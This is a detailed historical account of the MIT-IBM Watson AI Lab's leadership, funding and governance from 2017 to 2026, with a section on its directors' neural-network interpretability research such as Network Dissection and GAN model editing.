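# The leadership of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, 2017 to 2026

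## How authority in the lab is divided between MIT and IBM

The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab is a joint laboratory of MIT and IBM in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its researchers work on artificial intelligence, algorithms and quantum computing. From its founding in September 2017 until April 2026, it was called the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab (Watson is IBM's name for its AI platform), and most of its work was on AI. MIT and IBM researchers work on its projects together, and IBM provides most of the money.

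MIT and IBM run the lab jointly. Each provides a chair and a director. The chairs are senior officers who oversee the lab and share in the final funding decisions, and the directors are researchers who manage the lab together. MIT also has a second chair, whose title is co-chair.

### The 2017 agreement

MIT president L. Rafael Reif and IBM senior vice president John Kelly III represented the two sides at the signing ceremony. In the announcement of 7 September 2017, carried on the MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences website, IBM said it planned to invest $240 million over ten years. The money was to support scientists at IBM's research laboratory in Kendall Square and on the MIT campus next door. The lab's scientists would publish their work, and the founders hoped MIT faculty and students would start companies to commercialise it.

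Only $90 million of the $240 million total was for MIT research, according to MIT News' *New leadership for MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, published on 20 September. Neither announcement breaks down the remaining $150 million, but most of it presumably pays for IBM's own researchers and facilities.

IBM pays for both sides of the lab, and MIT's side gets three-eighths of the money. But from the start, the plan was for MIT and IBM to have equal numbers on the committee that considers proposals, and for each to have a chair and a director.

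### What the chairs and directors do

The founding chairs were Anantha Chandrakasan, then dean of MIT's School of Engineering, and Dario Gil, then vice president of AI and IBM Q at IBM Research. Antonio Torralba, a professor of computer vision at MIT, was the first MIT director, a more hands-on job than chair. Chandrakasan announced the appointment, and Torralba was to work under the oversight of Chandrakasan and Gil.

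The lab's chairs also have bigger jobs: Chandrakasan ran a school at MIT, and Gil ran AI work in IBM's research division. As chairs, they oversaw the collaboration and, as MIT later described it, decided the awards. The directors handle the rest of the lab's work. Chandrakasan expected Torralba to "design and implement" the research agenda with IBM's leaders and the lab's researchers. One of the first tasks was to set up meetings where MIT investigators and IBM staff could find each other and agree on projects. Directors also deal with the companies that join the lab. At a showcase in May 2022, they briefed visiting executives on where AI was heading and on the lab's research strategy, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021–2022 Annual Report* (2022).

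| Office | September 2017 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT chair | Anantha Chandrakasan | Anantha Chandrakasan |
| MIT co-chair | none | Dan Huttenlocher |
| IBM chair | Dario Gil | Jay Gambetta |
| MIT director | Antonio Torralba | Aude Oliva |
| IBM director | not named in the announcements | David Cox |

The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are* lists the 2026 names. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) already lists Huttenlocher, dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, as MIT co-chair. MIT has therefore formally had two chairs to IBM's one for some years. This doesn't show that MIT can outvote IBM, since the lists of officers include no voting rules, and it would be strange for IBM, which funds the lab, to accept such an arrangement.

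The 2026 relaunch added a layer of leadership below the directors. MIT and IBM each appointed one lead for AI, one for algorithms and one for quantum computing, six people in all. The joint announcement, MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, does not mention their having any power over awards.

### From proposal to award

The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Call for Proposals* for 2026 requires every proposal to have a principal investigator (the researcher responsible for the project) from MIT and another from IBM. Kenney Ng, IBM's lead for AI, helps applicants who are looking for a counterpart. This requirement probably matters as much as anything the chairs do, because they never see an idea that interests researchers at only one institution.

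The first round under the new name opened on 4 May 2026 and closed on 15 June. Decisions are due on 17 August, and work is due to begin on 1 September. The lab expects to hold two rounds a year. Applicants use the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Project Proposal* (2026) template to describe one year of research in five pages, including technical details, milestones, deliverables and a budget. The expected budget is $150,000 to $300,000 per project. Teams that have held an award before must also report the results.

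For what happens next, the fullest description is a few years older. MIT set out the sequence in its *Reports to the President 2020–2021*, a collection of yearly reports from the university's units:

1. Experts from the MIT and IBM teams review each proposal.
2. The steering committee, with equal numbers from MIT and IBM, holds an advisory discussion.
3. The proposals go into a ranking.
4. The chairs make the final awards.

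MIT did not specify who draws up the ranking. This matters because a chair with a hundred proposals and a full-time job elsewhere is likely to rely on it heavily. Formally, though, the chairs decide, with advice from the experts and the committee.

The 2026 call adds a requirement that researchers who win an award help review later submissions. It does not identify who makes the final decision, so this account of the chairs' role in awards relies on the 2021 description.

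### The steering committee

That description differs from the 2017 plan, in which Torralba and the IBM director were to co-chair a committee, half MIT faculty and half IBM researchers, that would "review and select proposals for funding" and give the lab strategic direction. If the committee had worked that way, researchers seeking funding would have had to persuade the directors.

By 2021 the lab had what MIT called a "new steering committee". It was again half and half, with four members:

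- Antonio Torralba, by then head of MIT's faculty in AI and decision-making
- Dan Huttenlocher, dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing
- Lisa Amini, director of IBM Research Cambridge
- Jeffrey Welser, who led IBM's Almaden laboratory in California and oversaw others abroad

Aude Oliva and David Cox, the directors at the time, are not on the list. The committee also now only advised on awards, whereas the 2017 plan called for it to select the projects.

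In 2021 the directors had no listed seat on the committee, and the chairs made the final decision. The chairs may have taken that power from the directors between 2017 and 2021, but there are more ordinary explanations. The 2017 text was a press release about a committee that had yet to meet, and "select" could have meant "recommend to the chairs" all along. It is also unclear whether "new" refers to a new body or to new members of an old one.

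Huttenlocher was a member of the committee that advised the chairs, but the lab's annual report for the same year lists him as a chair. MIT's report to the president for that year lists only Chandrakasan and Gil.

### Grants and spending

MIT's yearly reports give running totals for the lab's first four years.

| MIT's report for | Proposals since founding | Grants since founding | Spending in the year |
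|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 253 | 83 | not given |
| 2019–2020 | more than 330 | 93 | $6.4 million |
| 2020–2021 | more than 330 | 125 | $9.4 million |

MIT gave precise figures only for the first two years, when about one proposal in three won a grant. A reliable success rate can't be calculated for later years because MIT gave "more than 330" as both the three-year and four-year totals of proposals, although the number of grants had risen by 32. Those totals imply that the success rate rose from about 28% to about 38% in a year, probably only because MIT hadn't updated the number of proposals.

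The total in the grants column rises by only ten in 2019–2020, although the lab launched 50 new projects that year. The earlier total of 83 probably already included 40 projects due to start in autumn 2019. The other ten would then be the COVID-19 projects that the lab funded in 2020. The following year's figures are harder to reconcile, with 41 new projects but only 32 new grants. By 2026 the lab's total had passed 210 projects, involving more than 150 MIT faculty members and more than 200 IBM researchers.

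Spread evenly over ten years, $90 million is $9 million a year. Actual volumes were $6.4 million in fiscal 2020 and $9.4 million in the academic year 2021, for a total of $15.8 million, compared with $18 million at an even pace. The full $240 million would average $24 million a year, more than twice the actual volume in either year.

This comparison checks only the scale of spending. The 2017 announcements contain no promise of equal yearly payments, and the spending totals may include money from corporate members as well as from IBM. MIT also labelled the totals differently in the two years. It called the first "research volume", while the second included $8.1 million of research administered by the investigators' home departments. Still, MIT's side of the lab was spending roughly what one would expect from a $90 million share.

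No comparable sum is public for the next period. The April 2026 announcement includes no new funding figure, although in it Chandrakasan mentioned "our work together over the next 10 years".

### Corporate members

Since 2019 other companies have been able to join the lab as corporate members, investing alongside IBM in return for licences to selected intellectual property and other benefits. Cox and Torralba, the directors at the time, announced the programme in an IBM blog post of 17 September 2019, part of which survives in LittleSis' *Refinitiv is/was a member of MIT*. The first members were Samsung, Boston Scientific, the construction technology firm Nexplore and the financial data provider Refinitiv.

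Xconomy ran the headline *New Deals May Double $240M Funding For MIT-IBM AI Lab, Director Says*. By 2021 the lab had seven members, which had contributed $30 million, an eighth of IBM's $240 million pledge. MIT had reported the same $30 million a year earlier, so membership income may not have grown in between.

Each member company has influence over its own projects. In 2021 a member could have one to five active sponsored research projects, and in its 2021–2022 benefits brochure the lab offered members the chance to "drive project direction" around their own data and problems. One member, an unnamed manufacturer, wanted cameras to inspect its products automatically, but conventional methods required training a separate model for each of hundreds of product lines, which would have cost more than it saved. The lab's researchers developed a way to apply what a model had learned on one line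 to another. The lab reported that this reduced the training data needed by 70% and that it took 16 months to reach a pilot at the company's site. Another member, worried about losing customers, received a list of 175 possible marketing measures ranked by their estimated causal effect.

None of the four people on the 2021 steering committee came from a member company, so members could steer the work they paid for but had no visible vote on the rest of the portfolio. On its retrospective page, *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab counts 54 innovations that industry members put to use between 2017 and 2026. It is unclear whether the membership programme continues in its old form. The launch announcement doesn't mention it, and the 2026 call restricts project teams to MIT and IBM personnel, whereas members could once place their own staff on teams. This restriction may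 apply only to the general research round.

### The lab's place within MIT

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing (2021) listed the lab among its research units as "joint with the School of Engineering". The choice of chairs fits this joint arrangement, since in 2021 Chandrakasan was dean of the School of Engineering and Huttenlocher was dean of the College.

MIT's reports differ on how the lab joined the College. According to the 2020–2021 report, which ends with the names of Oliva and Chandrakasan, the lab joined in spring 2019 as one of six independent research units. The two previous reports place it under the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a campus-wide programme on natural and artificial intelligence that began in 2018. In the 2019–2020 report, the lab is a "founding Quest affiliate", and it was the Quest that joined the College, in January 2020.

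Both accounts could be true if the lab became a College unit in 2019 but kept reporting through the Quest for about another year. The Quest's leaders wrote about the lab as one of several collaborations and had little reason to record its separate status. By 2021, the College listed the lab alongside the Quest, and the lab was submitting its own report to MIT's president.

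## The chairs, from Dario Gil and Anantha Chandrakasan to Jay Gambetta

MIT has had the same chair since the lab began, while IBM has had three. Neither institution seems to have announced the IBM handovers when they happened, so the dates below are those of the earliest and latest documents that list each person as chair. The actual terms may be longer.

| Chair | Dates on record | Main job in that time |
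|---|---|---|
| Anantha Chandrakasan (MIT chair) | 2017 to 2026 | Dean of engineering, then provost |
| Dan Huttenlocher (MIT co-chair) | 2022 to 2026 | Dean of the Schwarzman College of Computing |
| Dario Gil (IBM chair) | 2017 to 2022 | Vice president of AI and IBM Q, then director of IBM Research |
| Sriram Raghavan (IBM chair) | October 2025 | Vice president for AI at IBM Research |
| Jay Gambetta (IBM chair) | April 2026 onwards | Director of IBM Research |

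### Anantha Chandrakasan

Chandrakasan is an electrical engineer who works on making circuits use less energy. As dean of engineering he "spearheaded" the lab's creation, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. The U.S. Department of Energy, Gil's present employer, similarly describes Gil as "the force behind the creation of" the lab in its short official biography, *Darío Gil*. These accounts don't really conflict, because an agreement of this size between a company and a university needs a senior advocate on each side, and each man's employer naturally credits its own.

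In early 2024 Chandrakasan became MIT's first chief innovation and strategy officer. His job was to develop plans for research, education and innovation in the priority areas of MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, which included AI, and to help find the money for those plans. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Newsletter January February 2024* (2024) still lists him as dean of engineering and MIT chair of the lab, so he seems to have kept both jobs.

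MIT named Anantha Chandrakasan provost, its most senior academic officer after the president. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab dates the news to 16 June 2025. He is no longer dean, but he remains a chair of the lab.

So the MIT chair has stayed with Chandrakasan instead of passing to his successor as dean of engineering. This has given the lab continuity and a chair with more influence at MIT than he had in 2017, though he presumably has less time for the lab.

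### Dan Huttenlocher

Huttenlocher is a computer scientist whose work includes computer vision and social media. He probably became co-chair between mid-2021 and late 2022. MIT left him off the list of chairs in its report for 2020–2021, but the lab's *Annual Report* (2022), which covers events as late as May 2022, includes him.

This dating assumes that MIT's list of chairs was up to date, and MIT wasn't always careful about that, since the same report gives Gil what looks like an old title. But the names on the yearly reports also support the dating. The 2020–2021 report ends with the names of Chandrakasan and Aude Oliva, the MIT director. The *Report to the President for year ended June 30, 2023* adds Huttenlocher as a third author (Oliva, Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher, 2023).

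MIT doesn't seem to have explained why it wanted a second chair. If it wanted to give the deans of the lab's two parent units a say, that reason no longer applied once Chandrakasan gave up the deanship, but MIT kept two chairs. Huttenlocher is now the only dean among the chairs, and Chandrakasan, his MIT co-chair, outranks him as provost.

MIT has used the titles loosely. *Creating AI that matters*, an MIT article of 21 October 2025, lists Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher as co-chairs. By April 2026, Chandrakasan was "MIT chair" again and Huttenlocher was "MIT co-chair". There is no sign that either man's authority changed in between.

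### Dario Gil at IBM

Gil earned his doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in 2003, before the lab existed. He spent more than two decades at IBM, according to *Stevens Alumnus Darío Gil '98 Confirmed as DOE Under Secretary of Science*, in Stevens News, which is published by the college where he earned his first degree.

Dario Gil was already responsible for IBM Q, the company's quantum computing programme, when he became the lab's first IBM chair, according to I-Connect007's copy of the founding announcement, *IBM and MIT to Pursue Joint Research in Artificial Intelligence*. The lab added quantum computing to its remit more than eight years later.

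Gil later became a senior vice president and director of IBM Research, in charge of the company's whole research division. The lab's 2022 annual report lists both titles, but MIT's report for 2020–2021 lists him as "vice president of AI at IBM Research", which is close to his title at the founding. MIT may have carried that wording over from an earlier year, so the lab's documents establish only that both promotions came between the founding and 2022. No IBM statement dating either promotion has been found.

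He still took some part in the lab after his promotion, speaking at its industry showcase in May 2022 about how classical, cloud and quantum computing would speed up discoveries.

### Gil's move to the Department of Energy

On 16 January 2025, President-elect Donald Trump announced that he had picked Gil for a senior science post at the US Department of Energy. Gil was then head of IBM Research and chair of the National Science Board (Axios, *Trump names IBM's Darío Gil for science post*, 2025).

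It took eight months for Gil to start the job. He testified before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources on 10 April (Gil, 2025, *Testimony of Dr. Darío Gil*). The committee approved the nomination, but the full Senate didn't vote on it for months. In August the Energy Sciences Coalition (2025), which has more than 100 member organisations, wrote to urge Senate leaders to take up the nomination as soon as possible.

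The Senate confirmed Gil in September 2025 in a single 51–47 vote that also covered dozens of other nominees, according to ExecutiveGov's *Dario Gil, Conner Prochaska Confirmed for Top DOE Posts*. The narrow margin therefore does not show what senators thought of Gil himself. He took the oath of office on 26 September.

Gil's title is Under Secretary for Science. Axios, ExecutiveGov and IBM all used a longer version, "under secretary for science and innovation", but the department's biography and his Senate testimony use the shorter one. He is the department's principal adviser on science and technology. His office supports all 17 US national laboratories and is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences. Its programmes include advanced computing, fusion, particle physics and biological research.

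Gil also runs the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the effort, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. The Council on Competitiveness' *Hon. Darío Gil* gives his second title as director of the mission. He still held both jobs on 20 November 2026, when Zhang interviewed him for the American Institute of Physics in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). In the interview, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis.

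### From Gil to Raghavan

IBM replaced Gil as head of research almost at once. On 30 September 2025, its chief executive, Krishna, told staff that Jay Gambetta would take over the next day (*IBM Names New Director of IBM Research*, 2025).

Gil took his oath on a Friday and Gambetta started the following Wednesday, leaving IBM Research without a named head for two working days. Krishna didn't mention an acting director. He also didn't give Gil's last day at IBM, so the gap may have been longer. If Gil stepped back while awaiting Senate confirmation, someone else must have run the division for weeks or months, and there seems to be no public record of who.

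The lab's IBM chair did not pass to Gambetta along with the directorship, at least not immediately. In an article of 21 October, three weeks after Gambetta's promotion, MIT named Sriram Raghavan, IBM Research's vice president for AI, as IBM chair of the lab. MIT could have been using an old title, as it had with Gil. But the article correctly identifies Chandrakasan as provost, an appointment MIT had announced only four months earlier, which suggests that someone had checked the titles.

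Raghavan began his IBM career at the Almaden laboratory in California, where he worked on language processing, data management and distributed systems. He then directed IBM's research laboratory in India and later took over the company's AI research worldwide. *Sriram Raghavan*, the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's profile of him as IBM chair, puts his team at more than 750 scientists and engineers. He was also responsible for moving research into IBM's software business.

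The lab was already part of that job. The MIT Club of Northern California's *Sriram Raghavan* describes him as overseeing IBM's AI research agenda across its own laboratories and about a dozen academic partners, including the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. It doesn't mention the chair, but he was an easy choice if IBM needed someone who knew the lab.

Raghavan's profile doesn't say when he became chair. The latest clear record of Gil as chair is from 2022, so Raghavan could have taken over at any point in the next three years. My best guess is 2025, when Gil's nomination made his departure likely, but Gil could also have handed the lab to Raghavan, his head of AI, earlier while continuing to run the division.

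### From Raghavan to Gambetta

Gambetta was IBM chair by 29 April 2026, when the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing announced the relaunch. He therefore took over from Raghavan within about six months of the October article. The announcement names Gambetta as chair but doesn't mention Raghavan or give a reason for the change.

One possible reason is that Raghavan changed jobs. According to IBM's *Sriram Raghavan*, he is now general manager of IBM Software in India and of the company's Software Innovation Lab, which works with IBM Research to turn its results into products. He no longer heads AI research. IBM doesn't date the move, though, so it may have come after he gave up the chair.

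The other likely reason is the lab's new interest in quantum computing, which is Gambetta's field. He is a physicist with a doctorate from Griffith University in Australia, and he had been at IBM for nearly 15 years when he took the post, according to Industry Insider's *IBM Names Jay Gambetta as Director of IBM Research*. Before becoming director, he was vice president of IBM Quantum. IBM's *Dr. Jay M. Gambetta* credits him with leading the development of Qiskit, IBM's open-source software for programming quantum computers, and with directing the work that first made a quantum computer available over the cloud.

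The Department of Energy credits Gil with the same cloud breakthrough, and he had been in charge of IBM's quantum work since at least 2017. IBM therefore had senior quantum people overseeing the lab for most of the years in which it worked mainly on AI, so Gambetta's arrival alone is too simple an explanation for the lab's turn to quantum computing.

IBM also has no obvious rule for choosing its chair. Gil in 2017 and Raghavan in 2025 were vice presidents responsible for AI. Gil ran all of IBM Research after his promotion, as Gambetta does now. The current chairs, Gambetta and Chandrakasan, hold more senior positions than the chairs did at the lab's founding, when one was a vice president and the other a dean.

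### The April 2026 relaunch

Four of the lab's five top leaders kept their posts through the relaunch, although IBM and MIT called it a new lab. Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher stayed as MIT's chairs, and Oliva and David Cox stayed as directors. Only the IBM chair had changed since the previous October, and Gambetta may have taken over before the relaunch.

The new name dropped both "Watson" and "AI". The change came more than a year before IBM's original ten-year commitment was due to end.

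These are the six area leads:

| Area | MIT lead | IBM lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Jacob Andreas, associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science | Kenney Ng, principal research scientist and the lab's science program manager |
| Algorithms | Vinod Vaikuntanathan, Ford Foundation Professor of Engineering | Vasileios Kalantzis, senior research scientist |
| Quantum | Aram Harrow, professor of physics | Hanhee Paik, director of IBM's Quantum Algorithm Centers |

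Andreas and Vaikuntanathan are in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, as are Chandrakasan and Huttenlocher. Harrow is the exception, and he appears to be the first physicist with a formal role in running MIT's side of the lab.

On the IBM side, Ng has the most visible administrative role, since he manages the science programme and co-leads AI. Paik also runs IBM's academic collaboration programme, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, so she works with other universities besides MIT.

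The area leads make the lab less dependent on its two directors for scientific judgement. Oliva studies natural and artificial intelligence, and Cox is a computational neuroscientist who runs IBM's work on AI foundations. Neither specializes in quantum algorithms, so it makes sense for them to have help from people who do. The leads' formal powers are less clear. The lab describes itself as "guided by" them, which could mean anything from giving occasional advice to choosing the topics for each funding round.

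The relaunched lab is also meant to complement two newer MIT programmes that Kornbluth had started, the MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium and the MIT Quantum Initiative. The announcement doesn't place the lab under either one or indicate that its chairs now answer to the heads of those programmes.

In late August 2026 the lab's leadership page still listed the same chairs, directors and area leads as in April. The lab's new name appears in *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment*, an MIT News article by Hinkel (2026) published on 2 September. Neither institution appears to have announced a change of leadership since then.

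## The directors: Antonio Torralba, Aude Oliva and David Cox

Antonio Torralba was the lab's first MIT director. Aude Oliva succeeded him around the start of 2020 and has held the post since. David Cox has been the only IBM director. All three have studied both natural and artificial intelligence. Torralba has built models of human vision, Oliva is both a cognitive scientist and a computer scientist, and Cox trained as a neuroscientist.

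### Antonio Torralba

MIT named Torralba director on 20 September 2017, 13 days after the founding announcement. He had a degree in telecommunications engineering from Spain and a doctorate in signal, image and speech processing from Grenoble, France. According to MIT News, his research ranged from recognising objects in pictures to studying the inner workings of neural networks. One of his lighter projects, Pic2Recipe, predicts a dish's ingredients from a photo and suggests similar recipes.

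Nine months later, on 11 June 2018, MIT's provost made him the first director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence, which had started that February. Schmidt (2018), in *Antonio Torralba appointed director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence*, praised his success at the lab and his talent for bringing people together. Torralba stayed on as the lab's MIT director. His holding both jobs probably helps explain why MIT's reports from those years treat the lab as part of the Quest.

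Torralba and Aleksander Madry, another MIT professor, also organised a Quest workshop on robust and interpretable deep learning. About 200 people came to hear how to attack neural networks, defend them and visualise what happens inside them.

### Debugging neural networks

At the lab, Torralba worked on that last problem with Stefanie Jegelka of MIT and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM. They wanted developers to be able to find faults in a neural network much as they find bugs in code. MIT gave the example of a network that mistakes a construction scene for a street bazaar. The tools would pinpoint the nodes behind the mistake, and developers would retrain them.

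Nodes, or units, are the small computing elements that make up a network's layers. They develop their functions during training instead of having them assigned, so anyone looking for a faulty unit first has to work out what the units do.

Torralba and Oliva had helped develop a way to do this before the lab existed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images with labels for nearly 1,200 visual concepts, from colours to whole objects. Their method has four steps:

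1. Run the images through the network and record each unit's activity at every position.
2. Mark the regions where the unit's activity is in its top 0.5%.
3. Compare those regions with the labelled regions for each concept. The score is the area that both cover, divided by the area that either covers.
4. Give the unit the label of its best match, provided that the score is above 4%.

Human raters found 71% of these labels descriptive in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they found only 37% descriptive, partly because the image collection had too few labels for simple colours and textures.

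The researchers also tested whether individual units were the right thing to examine. They mathematically rotated one layer's output, which mixed the units together without losing information, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In that network, the concepts did line up with individual units, which makes unit-by-unit debugging plausible.

The lab helped fund the next step, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), which studied image-producing generative adversarial networks (GANs). Some of the images had ugly distortions. A person could look at the pictures that activated each unit most and, in about ten minutes, identify 20 of a layer's 512 units as causes of the distortions.

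The team then switched those 20 units off. This reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units instead left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. The gains were large partly because the team ran the test on images in which the faulty units were especially active, and the average image would have improved less.

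The closest published work to MIT's example is *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), which the lab also supported. It studies a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The four units that mattered most for recognising a ski resort responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units from a 512-unit layer, without retraining the network, and measured how much worse it performed.

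| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would score 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. So the network relied mostly on 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and removing them had little effect on its overall accuracy. The pattern held on average across all 365 scene types.

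The diagnostic half of the debugging project worked well. In the same study, the researchers altered a photo of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. They found that the change had lowered the activity of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised that of the units for beds, sofas and heads.

The labels are approximate, though. The network's "airplane" unit scored only 9% on the method's measure of overlap with actual airplanes. Its activity alone still distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a separate image collection.

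### From finding faults to fixing them

Switching units off is a crude repair, and it isn't the retraining that MIT described. Torralba's group came closer in 2020 with *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, in which Bau, Liu and colleagues changed a rule inside a GAN by editing the weights of one layer, the numbers that determine what the layer computes.

They treated the layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key *k* represents a context, such as the top of a tower, and the layer's weights *W* turn it into a value *v*, the shape to draw there, so that *v* ≈ *Wk*. To attach a new value to a key while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, they changed the weights like this:

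W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Here W₀ is the original weights and *C* summarises all the keys the layer normally handles. *C* and *k* determine the direction of the change, and the vector Λ sets its size. Λ is chosen so that the layer produces the new value. Real layers also include non-linear steps, so in practice a computer searches for Λ instead of solving for it directly.

A user could make such a change from a handful of examples, in about eight seconds on one graphics processor. The group removed watermarks from a model's images, put hats on horses and made trees grow out of church towers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) then applied the idea to networks that classify images, the kind in MIT's example. This is probably the closest the work came to the original plan, though the method edits a layer in a chosen direction rather than retraining particular nodes.

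Later researchers tried to automate the diagnosis. Network Dissection can only find concepts on its list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) removed that limit with a system that describes each unit in ordinary language. In 2024 Torralba and Jacob Andreas, now the lab's MIT lead for AI, helped create MAIA, an AI agent that investigates units by experiment. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), MAIA collects images that activate a unit, forms a hypothesis and tests it over several rounds before answering. The lab still funds research in this area, including *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

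*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) credits Network Dissection with pioneering the automatic interpretation of neurons, but notes that its use on newer designs, such as diffusion models, was unexplored. Many researchers studying language models had meanwhile given up on single neurons in favor of sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a model's activity into more interpretable parts called features. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that describing a language model's computation takes no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. Torralba's early focus on individual neurons therefore looks more justified now than it did a few years ago.

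### The handover to Oliva

Aude Oliva was already effectively Torralba's deputy. By June 2018 she was the lab's MIT executive director, and she became executive director of the Quest the same day he became its director, according to MIT News' *MIT announces leadership of its Quest for Intelligence*.

Neither MIT nor IBM seems to have announced when Oliva took over the lab. Torralba was still director on 17 September 2019, when he and Cox launched the corporate membership programme. In January 2020 he stepped down from the Quest to head the AI and decision-making faculty in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. MIT recorded that move in its report for 2019–2020, where it also named Oliva as the lab's co-leader.

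January 2020 is therefore the most likely date for the lab handover too, but the report doesn't explicitly connect the two changes, so Oliva could have taken over a few months earlier or later. At the Quest, she became one of three co-directors, alongside James DiCarlo and Nicholas Roy.

Torralba stayed involved with the lab after his time as director. By 2021 he was on its steering committee, and in August 2026 the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab still listed him among its computer vision researchers.

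### Aude Oliva's research

Oliva heads the Computational Perception and Cognition group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Aude Oliva*, she has received a Guggenheim fellowship in computer science, a Vannevar Bush fellowship in cognitive neuroscience and a National Science Foundation award in computational neuroscience.

Oliva and Torralba had collaborated long before she succeeded him. Besides *Network Dissection*, they had worked on Places, the collection of labelled scene photographs that researchers used to train the ski resort network.

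At the lab, Oliva moved from studying still scenes to studying video. She and IBM's Daniel Gutfreund wanted machines to recognise events at a glance, much as people do. They trained models on Moments in Time, a set of one million short video clips. The models learned to recognise events such as pandas playing, robots dancing and a poodle jumping.

MIT said more about the hopes for the project than about its results. The researchers expected that if a model could grasp the gist of a changing scene, they could transfer that knowledge to other fields. The lab continued to work on the problem, and in 2020 it publicised a study in which a model compared events in different videos and identified the general concept that connected them.

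Oliva and Phillip Isola also organised GANocracy, a tutorial and workshop on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which can generate images. About 250 people attended, and the topics included uses of GANs, such as filling gaps in data, and the problem of deepfakes.

### Oliva's work with companies and students

Much of Oliva's job is working with industry. While co-directing the Quest, she was principal investigator of MIT's $25 million, five-year collaboration with the insurer Liberty Mutual. By 2021 she was director of MIT Quest Corporate. She is now director of strategic industry engagement at the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, where she arranges large collaborations that can combine research with support for students, according to the college's *Aude Oliva*.

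This suits her to a lab with corporate members, which by 2021 included the energy company Woodside, the bank Wells Fargo and the chemicals company Evonik. That spring she created and moderated a five-part series of online discussions in which MIT experts explained the state of AI, from new hardware to language models.

According to an MIT report that Oliva signed, the lab had funded research by 91 undergraduates since its founding, 48% of them women. It sponsored 35 undergraduate projects in the academic year 2021. One student worked on defending code-processing AI models against attacks designed to make them misbehave. The lab also awarded year-long research assistantships to six master's students, each with one supervisor from MIT and one from IBM.

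### David Cox

IBM took longer than MIT to name a director. It appointed Cox in February 2018, five months after the lab's founding. The first joint projects were already starting, so he presumably had little say in choosing them.

Cox studied biology and psychology at Harvard, then earned a doctorate in neuroscience at MIT, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *David Cox*. He returned to Harvard for 11 years, first as a research fellow and later as an associate professor, with appointments in computer science, molecular and cellular biology, and brain science. He studied the biological basis of intelligence there and how it could improve machines.

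According to IBM Research's page *David D. Cox*, Cox's Harvard group started two widely used pieces of software: Hyperopt, which automates the choice of settings for AI models, and Triton, which helps programmers get more performance from graphics processors and is now an OpenAI project. He also co-founded several companies, including DeepHealth, which makes AI tools for medical imaging.

Cox has given two sets of reasons for joining IBM. Xconomy interviewed him for *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs* in the month of his appointment, when he was on leave from Harvard, planned to continue his own research and was already collaborating with several MIT labs. Asked whether IBM was better at marketing AI than at inventing it, he said he had taken the job because he felt IBM was making a serious investment in the wider research community.

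By 2026, Cox was emphasizing resources more when he explained why he joined the lab. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, he recalled that AI research had been moving into industry because of its cost, even while he was a professor. The lab connected industry and academia, so he didn't have to leave academia altogether. He also liked building something from nothing, and because he had done his doctorate at MIT, working with the university again was "a bit like coming home."

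These accounts are compatible, but I'd put more weight on the second. In 2018 he was answering a criticism of his new employer. Eight years later he was still speaking on IBM's website, but many AI academics would recognise the attraction of computing resources.

His responsibilities at IBM have grown well beyond the lab. An undated biography on the conference site GOTOpia, *David D. Cox*, calls him director of exploratory AI research in its text, but its heading gives his later title, vice president for AI models. He held the later post by 2025 and was in charge of developing and training IBM's large language models, according to All Things Open's *David Cox*. By August 2026 he was vice president for AI Foundations. IBM doesn't appear to have published dates for these changes, and the last may have been mostly a change of title, since he still led language model research in 2026.

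### Why Cox thinks the collaboration lasted

Many partnerships between companies and universities fade after the first contract. Cox says this one has survived mainly because IBM chose researchers who knew the field and put them next to the campus. "If you just throw money over the wall, it's not going to work," he told IBM Research. Staff from both sides had to work together in person, with students coming and going.

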